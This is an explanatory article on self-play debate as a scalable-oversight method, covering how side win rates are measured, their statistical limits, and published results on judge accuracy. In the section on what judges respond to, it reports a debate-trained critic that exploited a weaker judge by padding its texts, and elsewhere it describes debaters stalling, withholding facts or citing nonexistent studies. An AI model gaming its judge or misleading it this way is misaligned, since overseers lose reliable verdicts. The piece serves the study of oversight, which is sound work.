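# Self-play debate win rates as evidence of which answer is better supported

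## What is measured when a model argues both sides of a question?

In AI research, debate is a protocol in which two AI debaters argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, either a person or another AI model, picks one. In self-play debate, both debaters are copies of the same model. A model can easily debate the same question hundreds of times, which produces a record of how many debates each answer won. Some of these records are very lopsided, but whether that means the winning answer has the better case depends on what the wins measure.

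### The debate protocol

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed self-play debate to train AI systems on tasks too hard for people to check directly. In their game, two agents see a question, each states an answer, and they take turns making short statements. A human then decides who won, following an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One agent's win is the other's loss. The agents choose their own answers and may choose the same one.

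Many later experiments assign the answers instead, so that each side always has a debater. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) uses a typical version. Each debater gets a nearly identical prompt with the rules, its assigned answer and the transcript so far. In each of three rounds, both debaters write up to 150 words at the same time, seeing only what the other wrote in earlier rounds. The judge then reads the finished transcript, which is at most 900 words, and gives a verdict.

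The format has changed little since. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Each copy had three turns, with 100 words a turn. One debater might argue that US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market in supersonic aircraft (true), and the other that the policy amounted to exploratory research (false). The researchers also had to instruct the debaters to stick to one line of argument, because models trained to be truthful can otherwise end up arguing for the same position in different words, leaving the judge nothing to choose between.

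In the AI literature, "debate" can also mean a method in which several models discuss a problem and then vote on the answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) distinguishes the two meanings. The voting method has no outside judge or assigned sides, and it doesn't produce the kind of win rate discussed here.

People want debate mainly for questions where nobody has an answer key. A computer can check a program by running tests, but it cannot check a short story or the design of an experiment that way, and these are two of the areas where Elasky and colleagues say AI training lags. Irving and colleagues hoped that debate would help because lying is harder than refuting a lie. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) points out that researchers with a source of truth would train the model on it directly, while researchers without one cannot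 measure whether debate reached the right answer. To get around this, researchers test debate on questions whose answers they know but the judge does not.

### The side win rate

A record of wins and losses needs no answer key. Take one question with two answers, A and B, one debating model and one judge. Run many self-play debates, half with A speaking first and half with A speaking second, and score each verdict 1 if the judge picks A and 0 if the judge picks B. The side win rate of A is the average verdict over both speaking orders:

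w(A) = ½ × (average verdict when A speaks first + average verdict when A speaks second)

The side win rate of B is whatever remains, 1 − w(A). The win-rate asymmetry is the distance from an even split:

asymmetry = | w(A) − 50% |

If A wins 72% of the debates, the asymmetry is 22 percentage points in A's favour.

Averaging over speaking orders matters because a judge may favour whoever speaks first or last. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, staged debates about who committed the crime in four detective stories, and side A always opened. Side A argued for the real culprit in two stories and for an innocent suspect in the other two. This balance supports conclusions about the whole set, but within a single story the design cannot separate the strength of A's case from the effect of its place in the order. When both debaters write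 simultaneously, the experimenter can correct for order by showing the judge the same transcript twice, with the speakers swapped. When they take turns, a swapped transcript makes no sense because the second speaker has already answered the first, so the experimenter has to run new debates with the other side opening.

The two halves of the average are also worth reporting, because a judge who always picks the second speaker gives A a side win rate of exactly 50%, and so does a judge who finds the two cases evenly matched.

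### Why the usual win rate hides the difference between sides

Most published win rates in this field measure which model is the better debater, not which answer is better supported. Khan and colleagues define a debater's win rate as the share of questions in a set on which the judge sides with that debater. They note that some answers are easier to defend than others, so a model could score well simply by being assigned the easy ones. To correct for this, they swap the assignments so that each model also argues the opposite answers, and they use the average of the two results as the debater win rate. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, do the same for the same reason.

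In a hypothetical example, models X and Y debate one question repeatedly, sometimes swapping sides. X wins 90% of the time when it argues A and 40% when it argues B.

| | X argues A, Y argues B | X argues B, Y argues A | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share won by X (debater win rate) | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| Share won by answer A (side win rate between two models) | 90% | 60% | 75% |

Both rows describe the same debates. The upper row shows that X is the stronger debater, and the lower row shows that A is the stronger side. If X and Y are copies of one model and A wins 72% of the time, the model wins 72% of its debates when arguing A and 28% when arguing B, which averages to 50%. The average would still be 50% if A won every debate. Researchers who rank debaters swap the sides in order to cancel out the advantage of arguing A, but anyone comparing the two answers needs to measure that advantage.

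Khan et al. and Arnesen et al. both use self-play to measure judge accuracy, the share of debates in which the judge picks the correct answer. This is the correct answer's side win rate averaged over many questions, so calculating it requires an answer key.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest published result to a side win rate on questions without an answer key. Four models debated 145 subjective questions in pairs, many of them moral dilemmas. Every model argued both stances, and the judge read each debate in both orders, giving 24 verdicts per question. The judge's agreement with itself about which side won a question averaged 84.5%, regardless of which models were debating. This was not self-play, because the debaters were different models, but the paper's model rankings, which balance the sides each model argued, do not show a tilt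 that large.

Asymmetry cannot be negative, so chance inflates it. If you toss a fair coin 24 times, the more frequent face will come up in about 58% of the tosses on average. With 100 tosses, the figure is still 54%. An agreement of 84.5% is far above these figures, but an asymmetry of four or five points in a hundred debates is about what an evenly balanced question would produce.

### What self-play removes and what it leaves

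If a strong model argues A and a weak one argues B, A may win because its debater is better. Self-play removes that explanation because both debaters have the same knowledge, fluency and word limit.

When a model debates a copy of itself, the win rate still reflects everything that differs between the two answers. The evidence may favour one, or one may be easier to defend in 900 words, whether or not it is right. The judge may have leaned towards one before reading anything, and the wording of the question may make one sound better. The debating model may also lean towards one. The two copies are equally skilled overall, but both may argue better for A than for B. Carro and colleagues found in their 2025 experiment that models were more persuasive on the side they already favoured.

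Irving and colleagues compare debate to the board game Go. If two copies of a strong Go program play many games from the same position and Black wins most of them, the position is probably good for Black, because the players are equally strong and the rules determine who won. In a debate, a judge decides the winner instead, so an answer's win rate measures how good its position is when a particular model argues both sides and a particular judge scores them.

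### How precise the number is

Suppose A wins 72 of 100 separate self-play debates, having spoken first in 50 of them. The side win rate is 72%, but another hundred debates would give a slightly different count. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the underlying rate in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the whole exercise. NIST's *Confidence intervals*, a page in the US standards institute's statistics handbook, gives the Wilson formula for a proportion. With p the observed share, n the number of debates and z = 1.96, the limits are

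[ p + z²/2n ± z √( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / ( 1 + z²/n )

For p = 0.72 and n = 100, this comes to about 63% to 80%. An even split is well outside that range, and a judge that favored neither side would produce a record this lopsided less than once in 10,000 tries.

The simpler textbook interval, p ± 1.96 √(p(1−p)/n), gives nearly the same answer here. It is unreliable for small samples or win rates near 0% or 100%, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against such approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points. If A wins 20 debates out of 20, the textbook interval runs from 100% to 100%, which wrongly implies no uncertainty, while the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%.

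Running more debates narrows the confidence interval for the side win rate. At 720 wins in 1,000 it is 69% to 75%, and at 7,200 in 10,000 it is 71% to 73%. But more debates reduce only sampling error, and they don't show why one side wins more often. If A is ahead because the judge was biased against B from the start, the same bias will still be present in the ten-thousandth debate.

Even the sampling error can be larger than it looks. All the debates on a question usually share one prompt, so a confidence interval computed from them applies only to that prompt. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), a study of models playing strategic games, found that intervals allowing for shared prompts and game histories were typically about four times as wide as intervals treating repeated trials as independent. This happens because repeating one item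 reduces the noise within that item but not the variation between items, as Miller (2024) explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

In debate, the corresponding items are different fair wordings of one question. If rewording typically moved a side's win rate by ten points (a made-up figure), a hundred debates on one wording would estimate the rate for the question in general to within about 21 points either way. Spreading those hundred debates evenly over ten wordings would reduce that margin to about 11 points.

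A side win rate of 72% does not mean A has a 72% probability of being right, because the rate also depends on the judge model's sampling settings. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Miller warns against lowering it to reduce noise, since doing so can change the quantity being measured. If a judge model gives A a 60% chance of being its verdict after every transcript, A wins about 60% of the debates with normal sampling. At temperature zero, the judge always gives the likelier verdict, so A wins every debate even though the arguments are the same. A record of 100 to 0 can therefore come from a slight but consistent preference for A.

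### Persuasive, supported, true

Readers may take a lopsided record in A's favor to show that A is more persuasive to this judge, better supported, or true. The record measures persuasiveness directly, within the limits just described. The other two claims need further argument, and either can be false while the other is true.

One factual question in the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues was whether a supersonic aircraft that crashed in 2000 was on a commercial flight or a test flight. It was on a commercial flight. But if the judge had never heard of supersonic passenger travel and found the idea far-fetched, "test flight" might win 72 debates out of 100. That judge would find it the more persuasive answer even though it is badly supported and false.

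A better supported answer can also be false. An answer is better supported if the available evidence and reasons favour it, and evidence can mislead. Someone whose only sources were engineering reports on prototypes might sensibly conclude that the crash happened during testing, and would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) notes that "being mistaken is not the same as being unreasonable." It also stresses that support depends on a person's total evidence, since a fact that supports a claim on its own may stop supporting it once other facts come in. This is a difficulty for debate because the judge sees only what two debaters fitted into a few hundred words, and the answer better supported by the transcript can be worse supported by all the available evidence.

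Suppose a model debates whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre at busy hours, and "yes" wins 72 of 100 debates. The judge finds "yes" more persuasive, but whether it is better supported depends partly on facts, such as what the charge would do to traffic, air quality and shop takings. It also depends on how much weight to give shorter journeys against the cost to poorer drivers. A second judge who accepted every factual claim in the transcripts but cared more about those drivers could pick "no" in most of the debates.

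The meaning of "true" is less clear here. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that the right answer to a question of values could be the one a person would give if they had no biases, all the world's knowledge and unlimited time to think. Philosophers call this reflective equilibrium. But the article also says that people and cultures would probably still disagree under those conditions, so there may be no single right answer for the record to support. Part of the question can still be made factual. "Would the charge cut average journey times within two years?" has an answer that the city could eventually check, so a 72–28 record on that narrower question could turn out to be right or wrong.

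## Why should the better-supported answer win more often?

A record of 72 wins to 28 shows that the judge found A more persuasive. It is a sign that A is also better supported only if support tends to produce wins. The argument that it does has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The two debaters are equally able.
2. The better-supported side has more good arguments and rebuttals available.
3. The debaters find those arguments and use them.
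4. The judge's verdict responds to them more than to anything else.
5. So the better-supported side wins more often.

Most of the argument's premises come from Irving and colleagues, who wanted a reason to expect honest debaters to win. Each premise is plausible in general but can fail on a particular question, and we can't detect that failure from the win rate alone.

### Equal debaters

Debaters need to be about equally strong because a much stronger one could tell lies that the weaker one cannot refute. Self-play gives both debaters the same general ability, but one copy may still argue its assigned side better than the other.

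Suppose a model that has been trained hard never to deceive anyone debates a copy of itself on whether a doctor should ever lie to a dying patient. The copy arguing "yes" may hedge and concede points, while the copy arguing "no" writes with full conviction. If "no" wins most of the debates, the reason may be the model's training rather than the strength of the case for "no".

### Harder to lie than to refute a lie

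The premise that the better-supported side has more to say goes back to Irving and colleagues, whose stated central claim is that in a debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie." They illustrate it with a game in which two players see a photo of a cat. One tries to convince a judge who can't see the photo that it shows a cat, and the other that it shows a dog. Each player may reveal one pixel. The honest player says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar says it is a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would continue above or below the rectangle, and the liar then has to explain that too. Each new lie has to fit the earlier ones, and the honest player needs to find only one point where the liar's account fails. Eventually they disagree about a single pixel, which the honest player reveals to the judge.

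In informal games, Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie. They still treat the claim as an empirical one that may hold in only some settings.

In the game as proposed, the agents choose their own answers, so neither has to lie. With assigned sides, one copy of the model has to defend the worse answer every time. It may not need to lie to do so, because it can make true but minor points and leave out the rest. Its opponent then has to bring in the missing facts and show that they matter more, which can be harder than catching a false statement.

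*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) analyzes when the truth wins in a simplified debate about a question whose answer depends on a set of facts. The debaters take turns revealing one fact each and cannot lie about them. The judge draws the correct conclusion from every fact but hears only N facts from each side. If the answer depends on N facts or fewer, the truth wins when both debaters play optimally, because either one can reveal all of the facts alone. If it depends on N + 1 facts, the outcome can be as wrong as possible.

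Suppose a bridge is safe only if ten parts are all sound. All ten are, but the judge starts by giving each part an even chance of being sound. In three rounds, the "safe" side can show that three parts are sound. Seven remain unknown, so the judge puts the chance that the bridge is safe at 1/2⁷, which is under 1%, and picks "unsafe". The "unsafe" side doesn't have to prove anything and can simply talk about something else. It would win every time this debate was run, even though the full inspection record supports "safe" and the judge reasons correctly. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair.

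They also describe how a debater can stall by raising a problem that sounds serious but has a good explanation, such as a supplier's failed audit that concerned a different product. The accusation takes one turn and the explanation takes another, so the other side has one turn fewer for its own case.

The premise does better where each argument is a separate piece of evidence. In that case, Kovařík and Carey show, the judge's belief has a simple form in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1−p), because each argument just adds its own weight. With both sides playing as well as they can,

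final log-odds for A = starting log-odds + weight of A's best N arguments − weight of B's best N arguments

In a debate of N rounds, only the best N arguments on each side count, and these can favour a different answer from the evidence as a whole. Suppose A has only two arguments, each of which multiplies the odds in its favour by 8, while B has ten, each of which multiplies the odds in its favour by 2. From an even start, all the evidence together favours B by 1,024 to 64, or 16 to 1. But in a two-round debate, A's arguments combine to 8 × 8 = 64 and B's to only 2 × 2 = 4, so the judge ends up favouring A by 16 to 1. The sides are level at six rounds, and B needs at least seven to win.

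Short debates favour answers with one or two striking arguments over answers that rest on many small ones. To address this, Irving and colleagues suggested that a debater could summarise all the evidence and let the opponent attack any part of the summary. They were not sure that this would work when the pieces of evidence can't simply be added together.

### Optimal play and actual play

Good arguments help only if the debaters find them. Irving and colleagues prove their main theoretical result for optimal play, in which each debater always makes the best available move. They replace the human judge with a computer program that has to reach its verdict quickly. With optimal debaters, this judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe this class contains far harder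 problems than the judge could solve alone.

A debate over how many primes there are shows how a weak judge can pick the better-supported answer. There are 78,498 primes up to one million, but suppose Alice claims there are 78,499. She also has to say how many lie in each half of the range. Her two figures must add up to her total, so at least one is false. Bob picks a false one, Alice splits that half in two and gives a count for each part, and they repeat this. After about 20 splits, they reach a single number that Alice counts as prime but isn't. The judge checks that number and gives Bob the win.

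Bob wins because he always knows which half is false. If he had to guess at each split, and Alice kept her error in only one half, his chance of reaching the bad number would be about one in a million. The theorem guarantees that Bob has a winning strategy, but a particular Bob may not be able to find it.

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that actual debaters fall short of optimal play. They hope that near-optimal debaters would sometimes miss arguments but wouldn't try to mislead, and they call this hope "far from a solid argument."

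*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes debates in which the side with the correct answer has the higher expected payoff even when it has limited computing time. This comes close to showing that the better side wins more often. But the result holds only where the judge follows a checking procedure that fits the problem, and again it guarantees only that a good strategy exists.

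*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) examines how debaters could learn such a strategy without knowing in advance what the judge will accept. For some problems, opposing debaters cannot learn the right answers, but cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. A few wrong verdicts from the judge can lead to many more wrong answers from the debaters.

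Irving and colleagues got close to optimal play in one small experiment. Two players saw a handwritten digit, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only six pixels that the players chose to reveal. The players planned each move by simulating 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge. The honest player won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could pick the most effective of nine false digits. Most of the successful lies were 8s and 9s, probably because the rules let players reveal only bright pixels. The honest player therefore couldn't disprove an 8 by showing a dark spot where an 8 would be bright.

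Language models debating in ordinary prose have no comparable way to search through every reply. In self-play, both copies also tend to miss the same arguments. Suppose they debate whether a herbal remedy shortens colds, and the best objection is that patients in the main trial knew who was getting the remedy. If the model has no information about this, the copy arguing "no" won't raise the objection however many times they debate, though a different opponent might have won with it.

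### What the judge responds to

Good arguments also have to affect the verdict more than anything else does. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found a clear case where this failed. They trained one model both to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions, with a weaker model judging whether each final answer was right. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer texts and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The model initially solved somewhat under two-thirds of the problems, so many of those wins were probably against correct solutions.

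Limiting the critic to 150 words largely fixed this. The judge's verdicts kept tracking correctness for much longer than without a critic. The model's best accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for a version trained with the judge alone and 77.3% for a version trained on the correct answers. So the rules of the debate can determine whether a judge's bias outweighs the arguments. Kenton and colleagues think that without such limits, models trained to debate will probably learn to exploit the judge by default.

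Their critic had learned through training what this judge rewarded. A model that only follows a prompt gets no such feedback, so it is less likely to find a particular judge's weaknesses. It may still write in a style that judges favor for reasons unrelated to the evidence.

### Competing advocates in economics

Economists have studied a similar question about lobbyists, litigants and sellers. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, asked whether competition between people with a stake in a decision brings out all the relevant facts, assuming that their information is verifiable, so they can withhold facts but can't fake them.

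A shrewd, well-informed buyer may not need competition between sellers. If a car dealer could prove that a car has low mileage and doesn't, the buyer can assume the mileage is high. A naive buyer won't make that inference, and adding a second seller doesn't generally solve the problem. But when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, competition can make up for some or even all of what the buyer lacks in knowledge and shrewdness, since one side has a reason to reveal what the other would hide. This is the most encouraging case for debate, because the judge often knows less than the debaters and one debater's win is the other's loss.

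In *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) come to a similarly hopeful conclusion about juries. Their jury starts out biased and treats evidence selected by the two sides as if it were a random sample. It still reaches the decision that full information would justify, as long as both sides choose to produce evidence.

Self-play debate may not meet the conditions behind these results. One condition is that, whatever the facts are, somebody wants them known. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011), in *Competition in Persuasion*, attribute this condition to Milgrom and Roberts. The condition can fail even when two debaters are perfectly opposed. For example, if they argue about whether a city should charge drivers to enter its centre, neither gains by mentioning that restricting lorries at rush hour would work better than either option.

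Advocates also need to be able to address each other's case. Gentzkow and Kamenica give an example with two drug companies that can each publish test results for their own drug only. If neither publishes, each sells to 25% of consumers. If both do, each sells to 34%. But a company that publishes alone drops to 20% while its rival rises to 40%, so both stay silent and competition leaves consumers knowing less. If the companies could publish results about each other's drugs, consumers would learn all the results. Rebuttals similarly let debaters address each other's case. A debate with only opening statements would be more like the case where both companies stay silent.

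The facts have to be hard to fake, too. A language model can cite a nonexistent study of 40 cities, and the judge may have no way to look it up. In a laboratory experiment by Albertazzi, Ploner and Vaccari, two equally informed advisers with opposed interests could misreport what they knew, at a cost to themselves. Decisions were no better with two such advisers than with one. But not every claim needs proof. Lipman and Seppi argue in *Partial Provability in Communication Games* that even a very limited ability to prove things can let people convey information. In a debate, the proof might be a passage the judge can read or a sum the judge can redo.

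Finally, Gentzkow and Kamenica assume that nobody can drown out the others with useless messages, but the critic that won by writing at length did much the same to its judge.

### From wins back to support

Even if all four premises hold and better-supported answers usually win more often, a reader who sees a 72–28 record has to reason in the opposite direction, from the wins to the support. That inference can be wrong because other things can also produce lopsided records, just as many people with a fever don't have flu.

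This matters most when the two answers are about equally well supported. The argument doesn't predict a winner in that case, so something else decides the debates, and even a slight but consistent preference in the judge can make one answer win much more often than the other.

The inference therefore needs a further premise, that better support is more likely to be the main cause of the asymmetry than all other causes combined. Suppose that of 100 lopsided records, 40 came mainly from better support, 25 from the judge's prior opinion, 20 from the wording and 15 from one side being easier to argue. Support would be the most common cause, yet anyone who always assumed it would be wrong 60 times. The argument that better support leads to wins doesn't show how common the other causes are, so researchers have to test for them separately.

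### Support on questions of value

Some questions that sound like matters of taste still have a factual answer. Kovařík and Carey use the example of choosing a restaurant, where the error in an answer could be how dissatisfied the diner would be there. The better-supported answer is then the one that the evidence about this diner favours. But whether a city should charge drivers may have no single right answer, and then it isn't obvious what it would mean for one side to have more good arguments.

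One reading is that an answer is better supported if the reasons for it survive criticism. Irving and colleagues illustrate something close to this with a choice of holiday. Bali looks better than Alaska until someone objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, but the objection fails because an expedited passport takes only two weeks. They say the full reason for an answer is the whole tree of points and counterpoints, and that a debate between strong players follows one path through it.

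The arguments about the driving charge also form a tree. One objection is that the charge takes a larger share of poorer drivers' income. Supporters can reply that the city could spend the money on buses, which many poorer residents use. But the buses may not run at four in the morning, when hospital cleaners drive to work. If every serious objection to the charge has a good answer and the objections to doing nothing don't, the charge is better supported on this reading, even if no further fact makes it right. Repeated debates then sample many paths through the tree.

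One objection is that someone has to decide whether a criticism succeeded. No office can settle whether shorter journeys for most people outweigh a higher cost for cleaners in the way the passport office can settle how long a passport takes. If the judge decides, then "survives criticism" seems to mean only "still persuades this judge". Irving and colleagues have a related doubt about whether people with mistaken moral feelings would let any argument change their minds on moral questions.

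The objection is right about the final weighing of values, but much of a debate about values comes before it. In a debate about charging drivers, for example, a debater can show that the buses don't run at four in the morning, or that the other side objects to the charge but accepts a fare rise that hits the same people harder. These criticisms can succeed whatever the judge cares about most. A side that wins because of them has more than persuasion in its favour, unlike a side that wins only because the judge puts speed ahead of fairness.

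Irving and colleagues suggest asking for the judge's opinion after each statement, which would let researchers check this reading. If reasons survive criticism, the judge's opinion should settle as the debate goes on. If the judge instead sides with whoever spoke last, even at the end, then the winning reasons went unanswered without having survived criticism.

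## Does the correct side win more often where the answer is known?

When questions have an answer key, researchers can count how often the correct answer wins. The usual measure is judge accuracy, which in self-play debate is the win rate of the side arguing for the correct answer, averaged over many questions.

If accuracy is above 50%, the correct side wins more often than the wrong side. That alone doesn't show that the debates helped, because a judge who already knew the answers would score well whatever the debaters wrote. So researchers also test the judge on the same questions without a debate. Suppose a judge gets 85% of questions right unaided and 79% after reading debates. The correct side still wins most of the debates, but the debates have made the judge slightly less accurate.

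Both figures matter when interpreting a 72–28 record on an open question. The first is how often correct answers win on questions of a given kind. The second shows whether the arguments contributed to those wins, which matters when nobody knows whether the judge's starting opinion was right.

### Stories the judge cannot read

The correct side has done best in experiments where the debaters have read something the judge hasn't. Khan and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words. They kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time answered correctly but fewer than half of readers with 45 seconds did. One debater argued for the correct answer and the other for the wrong answer that earlier readers had rated the most tempting. Both could quote from the story. A program marked each quote that matched the text exactly, and the judge was told to trust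 only the marked quotes.

With GPT-4-Turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, as both debater and judge, the judge was right 48% of the time from the question alone and 76% of the time after a debate. Human judges improved from 60% to 88%. When it could read the whole story, the model judge was right 92.5% of the time. Judges improved less when they heard a single model argue for one answer, which was wrong half the time. In that setup, the model judge was right 54% of the time and the human judges 78%.

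Khan and colleagues then asked whether better debaters would widen the gap between the two sides. They held a tournament among 20 debaters, all versions of four language models. Some versions wrote as many as 32 drafts of each argument, and another model picked the draft most likely to persuade the judge. The researchers gave each debater two Elo ratings, the kind used in chess, one for arguing correct answers and one for arguing incorrect answers. The first rating minus the second is the debater's correct-side advantage.

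Elo ratings are a form of log-odds, in which every 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. If one debater's rating is d points above the other's,

chance of winning = 1 / ( 1 + 10^(−d/400) )

When a model debates itself, d is its correct-side advantage. An advantage of 0 would give the correct side 50% of the wins, and an advantage of about 200 points would give it 76%.

The debaters were generally more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. In self-play on a separate set of questions, judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive models. If persuasive skill had helped both sides equally, accuracy would have stayed the same. The answer key wasn't used to select drafts, so the extra accuracy came only from trying harder to win.

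Arnesen and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind when they trained a model instead of selecting its drafts. They had Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, debate itself about similar stories and rewarded speeches that raised the judge's confidence in the speaker's answer. The trained model beat its earlier version in 82.5% of debates. Judge accuracy in self-play rose by 4 percentage points on 433 questions, a gain very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 10⁻⁶).

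The trained model's speeches contained nearly twice as many quoted words as before training, which probably explains part of the gain. Rebuttal seems to explain little of it. Across the stages of training, the judge was right in 77% of debates, and 75% of the time when it read speeches for both answers by models that never saw each other's arguments. Accuracy was also about the same in debates with only one round, where neither side could reply, as in debates with two.

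This counts somewhat against the idea that the correct side wins because lies are easy to refute. In these debates, the correct side seems to have won mostly because the story contained better quotes for it. This matters for open questions, where the better-supported side may have no decisive passage to quote and may have to win by showing what is wrong with its opponent's case.

The wrong side can also lose because its debater concedes. Khan and colleagues found that models often conceded when they had to argue for a wrong answer, even when told not to. Concessions raise judge accuracy without testing the arguments. If a model conceded every time it was assigned the wrong answer, accuracy would be 100%, but the method would be useless for questions the model couldn't answer itself. The researchers reduced the problem by rewriting the prompts and choosing wrong answers that the stories seemed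 to support.

The researchers also read all the debates that human judges got wrong, which made up 12% of the total. In two-thirds of these, the debater with the correct answer had chosen quotes poorly, often missing a passage that would have settled the question. In about a quarter, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotes at all. The judge had been careless in another quarter and had followed a mistaken intuition in only 5%. Some debates had more than one of these problems.

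### When the judge can see everything

The results are much weaker when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Khan and colleagues also tested this, using GPT-4 as both debater and judge on ten sets of questions. On nine of them, GPT-4 did worse as a judge after a debate than when it answered alone using the best of several methods. The exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions.

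Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) ran a much broader comparison in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, using 128 questions from each of nine tasks. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and either the same model or a weaker one judged. In three of the tasks, the debaters had an article that the judge couldn't see, and debate clearly beat having the judge answer alone without the article. In the other six, which included mathematics, logic, science and questions about images, debate gave a small advantage or none.

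The researchers suspected that the judges' training partly explained the result. Developers train and test models mostly on answering questions directly, so a judge model may be good at that but have little practice weighing two opposing cases. If so, a weak result for debate could reflect the judge's inexperience more than the quality of the arguments.

More capable models have since done better on some tasks with nothing hidden. Elasky and colleagues tested debate on competitive programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. In their version of debate, a proposer writes and defends a solution, a critic decides whether to agree with it, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. The researchers compared this with a version in which the judge heard only from the proposer.

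They scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by approving everything. They also reviewed the reasoning behind correct verdicts to see whether the judges had worked through the problems themselves.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in score from adding a critic | Judge checked for itself: without critic → with critic |
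|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (p = 0.23) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (p = 0.93) | 67% → 53% |

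The first gain was partly due to the wording of the judge's prompt, since a simpler prompt halved the gain to 7.3 points. In the three pairs where debate helped, it made the judge 7 to 10 points less likely to approve an incorrect solution.

The debater was better than the judge at solving the problems in all five pairs, but debate helped only in the three where the critic was also better than the judge working alone at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the other two pairs, the judges also checked less often once a critic appeared, and tended to summarise what the two sides had said.

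These scores aren't side win rates, because the critic could agree with the proposer, leaving no debater on the other side. Elasky and colleagues also warn that their explanation doesn't apply straightforwardly to debates with assigned answers. The experiment does show that arguments can help a judge who already has all the information. As in the story debates, the rebuttals added almost nothing. Judges who read only the opening statements gave the same verdict as judges who read the full debate in 94% to 99% of cases.

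### People and models as judges of the same questions

In the 2026 experiment by Carro and colleagues, copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned answers about little-known facts in science and technology, and both humans and models served as judges. The researchers wrote 100 pairs of statements on ten topics, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Nobody had a hidden text or a tool for checking quotes, and the human judges agreed not to look anything up.

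The experiment had 507 human participants, but only 92 were in the main before-and-after test of debate. The others heard from one side only, answered a different question afterwards or went on to discuss the debate in a group. Among the 92, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. If debates had no effect, a change this large would occur about 3% of the time (p = 0.028). After the debate, 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and 4 switched the other way. In the group that heard from one side only, accuracy fell from 51% to 49%, although people became much more confident.

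The debates helped these judges, but 57.6% is only 53 of 92 verdicts. The Wilson interval runs from 47% to 67%, so this group alone doesn't establish that the correct side wins more often than not. Another 232 participants read a debate and gave their own verdicts before holding group discussions. With them included, the correct answer's share rises from 48% before the debate to 59% (interval 53% to 64%) after it. The correct side wins more often than not in the combined group, but not by much.

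Human judges in the story experiment reached a far higher figure, 88%. The two studies differ in many ways, including the models and the questions, but one likely reason for the gap is that readers of the science debates could not check a claim. A debater defending the false statement about supersonic aircraft could assert that government research had found such flights unworkable, and a judge who had never heard of Concorde would have only the opponent's word against it.

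Model judges picked the correct answer much more often than human judges did, but mostly because they could already answer correctly without the debate. The table gives the models' accuracy when the researchers did not alter their opinions.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (92) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
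| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 0.068 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | < 0.01 |

GPT-5.2 was the only model judge that clearly improved. The fall for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, since a change of that size would occur about 7% of the time if debates made no difference. The fall for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, is too large to attribute to chance. It chose the right answer on nearly three-quarters of the questions before reading the debates and did no better than guessing afterward.

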